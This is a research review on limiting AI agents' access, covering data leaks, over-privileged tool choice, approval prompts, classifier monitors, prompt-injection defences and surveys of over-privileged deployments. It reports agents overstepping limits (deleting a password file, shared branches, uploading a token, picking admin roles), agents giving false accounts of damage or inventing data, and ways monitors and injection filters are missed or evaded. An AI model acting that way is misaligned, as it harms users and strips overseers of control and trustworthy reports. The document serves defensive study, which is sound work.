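If a clinic's form has a field for an insurance number that the user did not supply, the agent may search for it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms. Each agent received a short summary with everything it needed except one field, but it could also open fuller records, such as a folder of medical documents or the user's shopping account. The website contained a request for the missing field and a suggestion that other information would be helpful, but no hidden instructions.

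Across three agent frameworks and models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the average disclosure score for completed tasks was about 37%. This score combines one for unneeded information about the user and one for information about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. In the medical task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.3% for unneeded information about the user when the summary lacked a field, compared with 44.5% when the summary was complete. The agent scored higher because it searched the records for the missing field and found much more than that field.

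The effect varied. In the travel task, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they paid more attention to the website's suggestions. In the job application, three models invented an email address in every run instead of searching for the real one. They disclosed nothing extra, but the application failed.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and least privilege are necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because none of its conditions blocked access to the records. The strictest condition told agents which sources to use and to leave unavailable fields blank. In the medical task, this instruction stopped the disclosures, but agents still opened sensitive records and the average completion rate fell from 41.7% to about 30%. Across all four tasks, agents given this instruction completed 29.8% of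 attempts, and 23.3% of attempts were both complete and free of unauthorised disclosure. About a fifth of the completed attempts therefore included an unauthorised disclosure. A host that refused to open the records would have prevented those disclosures, though it could not have supplied the missing field.

The researchers propose a check just before submission, in which a separate model compares the form with the summary and clears optional fields whose contents did not come from the summary. In tests with three models, this removed over 96% of the disclosure without reducing the completion rate. The check is a compensating control, because the agent has already read the private records. It also cannot clear a required field. GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title that were not in the summary into a required field about work experience, and the check did not remove them.

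The distinction between supplying less data and making less available also applies to an agent's memory. AgentSandbox discards each temporary agent so that it does not carry private data or hostile text from one task to the next. AgentDojo cannot measure how much this helps because each of its sessions contains only one task. GapLeak changed the summary but did not vary how many records the agent could search or how long the store kept them. Neither experiment therefore measures the benefit of a smaller store, or how quickly leaks would fall as the retention period got shorter.

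### What the remaining data can reveal

The law requires organisations to minimise personal data partly to protect privacy. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, argue that a smaller dataset may not do so. They used several methods to remove individual entries from training data while keeping the trained model accurate. They could cut a bank's marketing dataset of 11,162 customers to 18.75% of its original size with only a 2% drop in accuracy.

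They then tried to match complete records to what was left. For each person, the attack ranks the reduced records from most to least likely match, and the re-identification risk is

(1/*n*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of people and *r*ᵢ is the position of person *i*'s true record in the ranking. A correct first guess scores 1, and a correct record in tenth place scores 0.1. On a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the risk stayed close to 1 for most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. Each image has so many values that a small share of them can distinguish it from the rest. The mismatch was smaller in the bank data, but there too some reductions in size brought little reduction in risk.

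Missing values are also easier to guess when they are related to the ones that remain. Software could reconstruct much of the digit images with half their data missing. Similarly, in AirGapAgent, when a task did not call for the user's gender, the minimiser left it out 73% of the time, but the agent protected it in only 39% of its free-text answers to hostile questions. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an agent can guess a gender from an email address.

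There are good replies to this criticism. The matching attack assumed that the attacker already held every complete original record, and a thief who started with less would presumably find fewer matches. Most of the methods also tried only to preserve accuracy, so they had no reason to remove the values that identify people. Ganesh and colleagues corrected this by giving each entry a score

*C* = *B* + β*V*

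and removing the entries with the lowest scores first. *B* is 1 if the original method would keep the entry and 0 if it would not. *V* is lower for fields with many different values, such as phone numbers, and β sets how much privacy counts. With β at 1.5, the re-identification risk for the digit images fell by more than half at the same loss of accuracy. Raising β to 3 gave a worse balance, though still a better one than ignoring privacy.

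An organisation can usually build an equally useful model from many different subsets of its data, so it can choose one that exposes people less. When the researchers reduced the bank data five times with the same method, no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about a quarter. The organisation should also check whom the reduction protects. Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to remove data resembling the majority, which could leave minorities more exposed.

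The evidence from prompts is more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues had two other models try to recover the hidden details from the shortened text. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered 2.7–7.7% of the details that the search had removed and 5.6–14.9% of those it had generalised. In one set of conversations, their first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time with the original text and never with the shortened version. The models had only the message, and someone who knew the user would do better. Still, the results support removing a detail rather than generalising it when doing so doesn't make the answer worse.

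The criticism is therefore a good reason not to judge privacy by the amount of data removed. It is a weaker objection to minimisation if whoever chooses which fields to keep considers what those fields reveal.

### Hazardous material in training data

Data that a model has learned from is much harder to withdraw than a field in a prompt. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples they choose). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer were enough to defeat earlier safeguards.

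One research team tried leaving hazardous material about biological threats out of the training data from the start. Their filter first searches each document for terms associated with such threats. If a document contains at least two, one version of the filter uses a small classifier to decide whether to keep it, and a stricter version discards it. The stricter version removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered data.

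The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and were not noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

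The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the other safeguards had resisted. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is applied after training to disrupt a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It quickly lost its effect even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This is strong evidence that it's harder to teach a model knowledge it never acquired than to undo a safeguard that suppresses knowledge it has. But the tests used fairly small models and measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out an attack.

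The protection disappeared when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An agent that can search the web could fetch such text, so filtering the training data does not replace control over what the agent can read. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

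The ability to use supplied text could be an advantage in a model that a company runs on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep sensitive biological information in a separate database and let the model access it only for trusted users. Access would then depend on a permission that the company could withdraw without retraining the model.

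## Experiments on instructions, approvals, filters and monitoring

An operator who leaves an agent with broad access has to keep it within its task by other means, such as the model's restraint, the user's instructions, an approval step, a filter on incoming text, or monitoring and a way to undo mistakes. Researchers have tested all of these, and some work much better than one might expect from the argument for removing access, especially when nobody is attacking the agent.

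### Whether models choose narrow tools

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether agents limit their own access. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three narrow and three broad, any one of which can finish the task. To look up a meeting, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also searches email and files. The researchers made narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

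Six of the eleven models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even the careful models chose broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. About nine in ten of its over-privileged choices followed an error, although a lost connection does not suggest that a task needs more authority. An operator who tests an agent only when every service is working could badly underestimate how often it uses its broadest tools.

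Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. After one such method, Ministral 8B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is likely because the tasks were harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse them.

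Measures aimed directly at over-privileged tool use did better. The researchers told three small Qwen3 models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced over-privileged use, but the effect weakened once narrow tools began to fail. They then trained the models on examples of careful choices and rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools. Over-privileged use fell to 39.7% in Qwen3-4B, 27.0% in Qwen3-8B and 18.9% in a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts, with little loss on general tests. These rates are still too high for an operator to rely on training alone, but training could reduce how often an agent requests extra access under a just-in-time system.

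*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on choosing among skills, which are written guides to one kind of task and the tools it calls for. Across ten models, 35.5–52.7% of choices failed, mostly because the model picked a broader skill than the request needed. These rates aren't comparable with ToolPrivBench's, because many of the requests in *FORTIS* were deliberately ambiguous, the broader options were often more convenient, and nobody told the models to prefer less privilege. The results do suggest that greater capability alone doesn't make models restrained, though Anthropic and OpenAI have released further models since the test.

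### Stating what the task allows

An agent may overstep because nobody told it where the task ends. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this with harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products in the paper's example deleted that file.

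Claude Code went beyond the task in 17.1% of paired test runs when the request did not state what the user had agreed to, and in none when it did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product around it. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates. The scoring does not count whether the agent finished the task, which favours products that stop more often.

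Qu and colleagues treated the effect of the statement as a measurement problem, because an agent that reads the boundary no longer has to infer it, but the effect is useful to an operator. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They added one sentence to each request, saying for instance that the agent could delete only development files belonging to a named person and project. With this sentence added, none of the three products they tested proposed an action outside the task in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for OpenAI's Codex. Few permission limits have improved the task completion rate nearly as much.

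The researchers took those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so each was complete and correct. Real users would leave things out. The researchers also didn't try to talk the agents out of obeying, whereas the AirGapAgent experiment used hostile questions to do so. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. The software had removed some of those instructions from the model's input when it shortened a long conversation, and a better model can't fix that. Public reports can't show how common such failures are.

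### What people approve

The usual safeguard for a risky action is to ask the user to approve it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything by habit.

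In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might refuse more often. The test environment is a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, which fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

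Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In 80 of the 290 reports examined by Zhong and colleagues, users had switched on automatic approval. The problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people noticed or understood the permission screens their phones showed when they installed an app. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending fewer, though it did not test this on people.

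In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven. The short session and plain-language prompts probably helped. The roughly 40% that got through includes some fairly harmless actions that people may have been happy to allow, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

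Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask" and people approved two-thirds of the prompts. The "never" rules, a form of permission reduction chosen by the user, blocked all 31 actions they covered, partly because the researcher had already assigned every action to a category. When a language model sorted real tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

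These results weaken the common argument that approval lets operators keep broad access safely. They also complicate permission reduction because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, users who must approve every extension of narrow access are likely to grant broad increases.

Systems can improve approval requests by asking less often and about larger decisions, such as a whole plan. They can also show what a command does instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to run a deployment program that also replaced a source file with a comment. Claude Code's automatic check allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested. A different automatic approver blocked it after receiving a short report of the command's effects in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system). The agent then copied the files itself without damaging anything.

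Approval rates measure only part of how people supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Letting another model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each risky action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage clears most actions, and a slower stage reasons about the rest. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

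In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have helped very little. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic sells the product it was evaluating. Even so, the case for replacing routine approval prompts with a classifier looks strong, because the prompts prevent so little harm.

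Anthropic's auto mode classifier is a weaker case for keeping access that nobody needs. In its earlier report, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic said that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

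Yang, Zhou and colleagues found much higher miss rates, because their benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each task unclear. During the original runs, the automatic checks in three products approved 54–93% of out-of-scope actions. The researchers then sent the same actions to the checks again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked | With the limits stated |
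|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so no checker could have known about them. More capable models did not solve this. The high miss rates mostly reflect missing information, while the 89% from Anthropic's study comes from the easier task of recognising a command that would be dangerous in almost any context.

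Some errors remained after the limits were clear. In one run, Codex's checker classified 30 medium-risk actions as probably not authorised by the user but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Other errors arose because auto mode hides tool results from its classifier to protect it from instructions planted in them. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result that the classifier cannot see. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, checkers that could not see tool results approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% for checkers that could. Showing a checker the results gives it more information about the action but also exposes it more to prompt injection.

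The sentence that made these checks work resembles the authorization envelope that Surapani and colleagues found missing from ordinary requests. If someone can write down that an agent may delete only one person's files in one environment, a service with sufficiently precise permissions could enforce that rule directly. The checker is most useful when the service lacks permissions that precise.

### A direct comparison

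*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared approval with narrower permissions on the same tasks. It takes AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, generates thousands of calls an agent could make, and checks which ones each defence would allow, whereas most benchmarks record only what an agent tried to do. In one task, the agent has to update a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The same tool could redirect a different payment to an attacker, so a defence that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish the two calls.

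The score is the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm. A reversible read of the user's own data counts as 1, and an irreversible action involving money or another person counts as 27. If a defence faced one of each and allowed only the read, its score would be 1/28, or about 4%. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Change in task completion rate |
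|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the request | 8.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | Rules on where data may go | 9.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | Rules for each task, updated as it proceeds | 10.3% | No change |
| AC4A | Rules for each task, written once | 11.1% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model blocks dangerous actions | 30.1% | −3.4 points |
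| List of permitted tools | Only the tools the task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | Not reported |

Auto mode left about three times as much unneeded access open as Progent, which lost no tasks. This is good evidence that a general approval classifier can't replace permissions written for the task. But a bare list of the right tools did slightly worse than auto mode, so an operator may gain less from only shortening the tool list than from keeping the tools and adding a good classifier.

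Permission Assistant is also an approval step, which complicates any simple ranking. It uses the user's request and the proposed call to predict whether the user would permit the call. Auto mode mainly looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The difference in their scores probably comes more from what each model has to judge than from any general weakness of approval. The four lowest scores are also too close to rank with confidence.

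The comparison has other limits. AgentDojo's own code confirms only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules about what a task needs. Auto mode was built for coding, while these tasks involve banking, travel and office work. The scores also measure the access left open rather than any harm that resulted.

### Filters against prompt injection

Injection filters can do well against fixed sets of attacks, and so can newer models without any filter. Sharma, Lin and colleagues could not use AgentDojo's standard attack to compare defences because it no longer worked on their undefended agent. Two years earlier, the same attack had succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of the test pairs.

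The most favourable recent result comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which warns the model about suspicious text and checks its actions. With the safeguards off, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still 0.09%, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Codex's automatic review made a bigger difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

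Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent evidence, so the relevant sample is the 72 scenarios. If they are a fair sample, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of similar scenarios even though none succeeded in the test. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one.

Results against adaptive attackers are much worse:

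- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against three of the four injection detectors it tested.
- *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an evaluation in which eight published defences each failed more than half the time.
- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.
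- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that prompt injection is still unsolved, and that more capable attackers do better.

Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attacks with little inconvenience to the user. But an attacker who can keep trying has the advantage, as the repeated-attempt calculation shows.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary code to check each response before the user received it. Like a withdrawn permission, this check works outside the model. It suits secrets that software can recognise, but would be harder to apply to a private fact that a model could express in many ways.

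### Misuse of access the task needs

The safeguards have their clearest advantage over permission reduction when an agent misuses access it needs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Claude could not have done the task without the power to assign roles, but auto mode compared the chosen role with the request and blocked the action.

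In another case, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs. An agent that manages a cluster may well need to stop processes. A limit on how many it could stop at once would also have helped, but only if someone had thought to set one beforehand.

### Failures nobody expected

Monitoring means recording what an agent does and checking the record, either as it works or afterwards. It lets an operator discover failures that nobody anticipated and remove the access that allowed them. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster. The 52 actions used to test the auto mode classifier came from real sessions of this kind.

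Outside testing can serve the same purpose. Apollo Research ran synthetic attacks against auto mode's classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

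A monitor has to check the effects of an agent's actions, because the agent's own account is unreliable. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. Most users noticed the damage at once, but some found it later, and a few, typically in cases of stolen credentials, would not have known without a security researcher. Monitoring may reveal such a theft quickly enough for somebody to revoke the token, but it can't undo the exposure of data the thief has already seen.

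### Undoing the damage

Recovery is the remaining job that permission reduction can't do. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. Their response was YoloFS, a filesystem (the software that stores and finds files) that lets an agent work freely on changes that aren't yet final:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores any changes separately from the user's real files.
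2. YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

In a test of 11 routine-looking commands that secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, one deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and the agent treated this as part of deployment. The real files were still intact, so the user could reject the changes. The test projects were only 10–41 lines long, which makes unexpected changes easy to spot.

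On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Making changes reversible can therefore reduce approval fatigue as well as damage. A similar approach works for other kinds of data. For example, the hosting company Railway delays deletion.

Staging is also partly a permission limit, since the agent can write only to a provisional copy. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% involved deleting them, and 17% involved leaked secrets. A system like YoloFS could often reverse the overwriting and deletion but not the leaks, so YoloFS also has access rules for individual files and folders. By default, it asks the user before a command reads anything in their home directory. If the user denies access to a key stored there, the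 denial applies to every command the agent runs.

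## Measurements and surveys of access in deployed systems

The benefit of removing unneeded access depends on how much of it deployed systems have. Parkinson and colleagues quote findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged and that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure comes from a study of AI systems, and they aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of workflows and the second is a share of permissions.

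### GitHub workflows

A GitHub workflow is a script that runs automatically when something happens in a software project, for example to test new code. GitHub gives each run a token for the project's repository. At the time of a 2022 study, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, the token could change the project's code by default, and developers could restrict it with a permissions setting in the workflow file. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of the workflow files lacked this setting, while only about 900 had it.

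The researchers counted write access as excess, reasoning from the principle of least privilege that automated testing and deployment should not need to change code. They did not check what each workflow needed. But some workflows exist to make changes, and the sample may contain more of these than usual because the researchers found repositories by searching for events created by GitHub's automation account between 2019 and July 2021. A project whose workflows only ran tests would probably not have appeared. The 99.8% figure is therefore good evidence that developers leave a permissive default in place, but a poor estimate of how many workflows could do without write access.

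GitHub (2023) later made the token read-only by default for new organisations, but left existing ones as they were. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) found that 71.2% of 382 workflows had no permissions setting. This is weaker evidence of excess permissions than it would have been in 2021, because a workflow file doesn't show whether the organisation has already made its tokens read-only.

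A stricter study looked inside the workflows. Each workflow contains jobs, and each job contains steps, many of which run code written by strangers. Every step receives all of its job's permissions. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, called a job over-privileged if at least one step had a permission that only another step needed. The latest version of the paper uses workflows collected in October 2026, and the result depends heavily on what is counted:

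| Jobs and permissions counted | Over-privileged jobs |
|---|---|
| All 12,915 jobs in the sample | 5,986 (46.3%) |
| Only the 6,175 jobs with several steps whose needs were known | 5,986 (97%) |
| 39 jobs that the researchers ran and observed | 38 (97%) |
| The same 39 jobs, ignoring permission to read data that is already public | 14 (36%) |

The researchers picked the 39 jobs for variety from those they had already judged over-privileged, so these jobs can't show how common the problem is. If the 39 jobs were typical, ignoring reads of public data would lower the 46.3% figure to about 17%.

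### Cloud identities

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments across Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Microsoft compared the permissions each identity (any person or program with an account) had with those it used.

More than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything. The platforms have over 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would have used only 1%. The share of permissions used therefore depends partly on how finely the platforms divide them. The report also recommends a product that Microsoft sold for finding and removing unused permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports a somewhat higher figure from the security company Permiso, which found in 2022 that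 users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions.

Microsoft reported that workload identities, which include apps, services and scripts, outnumbered people ten to one and used less than 5% of their permissions. More than 80% of them were inactive. Workload identities are the closest category to AI agents, which Microsoft did not report on separately.

### Why unused does not mean unneeded

Microsoft called an identity inactive if it had used none of its permissions for 90 days. Suppose a program needs the right to restore a database from backup about once a year, at unpredictable times. That right would look unused in about three out of four 90-day periods. An operator who removed it for that reason might discover the mistake during an outage.

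Moazen and colleagues found a milder case in their sample, a step that opens a pull request only if the job has changed some files. It opened none in the test run, but it would need the permission in a run that did change files. They also found six opposite cases, where a reference database listed a permission that the step never needed because it used a different token.

A rare need seldom justifies a permanent permission. Microsoft recommends just-in-time access for high-risk permissions, and this approach would suit most recovery work. The operator would have to make sure the system that grants access still works during an outage.

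Logs can also make unneeded access look necessary. In the ToolPrivBench experiments, agents often chose a tool with broad permissions when a narrower one would have been enough, and a log would record those broad permissions as used.

Analysing a program's code avoids the problem of rare tasks, because the code for a yearly job is there all year. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) took this approach with 789 applications from public repositories, written for a service that runs small functions in Amazon's cloud. Their software listed every cloud operation in the code, worked out which permissions those operations require, and compared them with those the developer had granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of applications had more than they needed.

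On average, applications were granted 683 permissions and needed 2.4, which looks far worse than the median. (The paper's introduction gives lower averages, 419 and 1.6.) Most of the excess comes from wildcards, which grant a whole group of permissions with a single symbol. The 23% of applications that used wildcards account for about 98% of all permissions granted, so the median is a better guide to the typical application.

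The researchers also tested the reduced permissions on five applications. One could not be deployed, and problems with the test environment prevented many of the other comparisons. The researchers found one function that the reduction had broken. This function contacted the cloud through another company's software, which their analysis had not followed.

Both methods are harder to apply to agents. A log shows only the tasks an agent has had so far, and an agent's code may contain a general tool whose use depends on the model's output at run time.

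### MCP servers

Measurements of MCP servers are more directly relevant to AI systems, because developers write these servers for AI models to use. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 servers from an online directory. They found network operations in 1,438 of them (56%), system operations (such as starting other programs) in 1,237 (48%), and file operations in 613 (24%).

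These numbers show that powerful operations are common, but the researchers did not test whether the servers needed them. A server that fetches weather forecasts, for example, has to use the network. The scan also gives little information about how much access each server has. MCP servers often run on the user's own computer with few restrictions, so a server whose code never opens a file may still be able to read all the user's documents.

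In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the level of access requested in each MCP server's setup instructions with the highest level its code appeared to require. From 10,862 servers in two public collections, they identified 272 that work with a common type of database and obtained the code of 254. They sorted operations into three levels: reading, changing data, and administration.

In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level of access than the code required. The instructions for 47 servers specified full administrative control, although 31 of these servers only read and added data. One set of instructions recommended an account with unrestricted access for a server that only read three tables describing the database. Ma and colleagues also found working passwords or similar credentials written into the code of 46 servers.

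The 81.5% figure could be too high, because some servers let the model write its own database commands, and the comparison leaves out commands configured only at run time. It could also be too low, because with only three levels of access, a server that can read every table but needs only one does not count as over-privileged. The sample consists of public code and instructions, and careful operators may grant less access than the instructions suggest. Even so, this is the best direct evidence that software built for AI agents commonly requests more access than it needs. It is hard to explain otherwise why 31 servers requested full control with no visible use for it.

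*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 40.55% of about 7,973 live servers let anyone see their tools without logging in. This figure measures who can reach a server rather than how much the server can do. A server that searches public documentation may not need a login, but if an open server also has excess permissions, a stranger may be able to use them.

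### Connectors and browser extensions

The evidence on connectors is more limited. *OAuthHub* (2026) covers 62 apps from Google's marketplace, 11 of which the researchers tested by hand. Canvas, a learning platform, requested full access to a user's Google Drive but only read files, to let students choose one to submit. The researchers could see only the user's side of the traffic, so the company's servers might have done more than read files. They concluded that Google's permission scopes are too coarse, which forces apps to fetch raw data and discard what they don't need.

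These were not specifically AI products, but AI assistants connect to Google through the same kinds of scopes. In their earlier study, Zhu and colleagues found that six ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested more access than their tools needed. This shows that the problem extends to AI, but not how common it is there.

The available measurements of browser extensions concern data. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes an audit in which AI extensions shared the content of web pages, users' prompts and identifying information with outside tracking companies. An extension can summarise a page without a tracking company, so there is a strong case that this sharing is unnecessary, even without a count of permissions. The paper also cites audits of Actions, which connect customised versions of ChatGPT to other services. Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed their data collection in their privacy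 policies, and some collected data that OpenAI prohibits.

### What organisations report

Surveys cover agents inside companies, where researchers can't inspect the code, but measure only what managers know and are willing to report. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for a report called *Agents Without Guardrails*. EMA compiled the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. TechInformed reports that the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

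The 65% combines two groups. In 29% of organisations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope with a measurable impact, and about 36% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Even if the sample were random, the 65% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. An action outside the intended scope also doesn't prove that the agent had unnecessary permissions, since an agent that needs to send email can send it to the wrong person.

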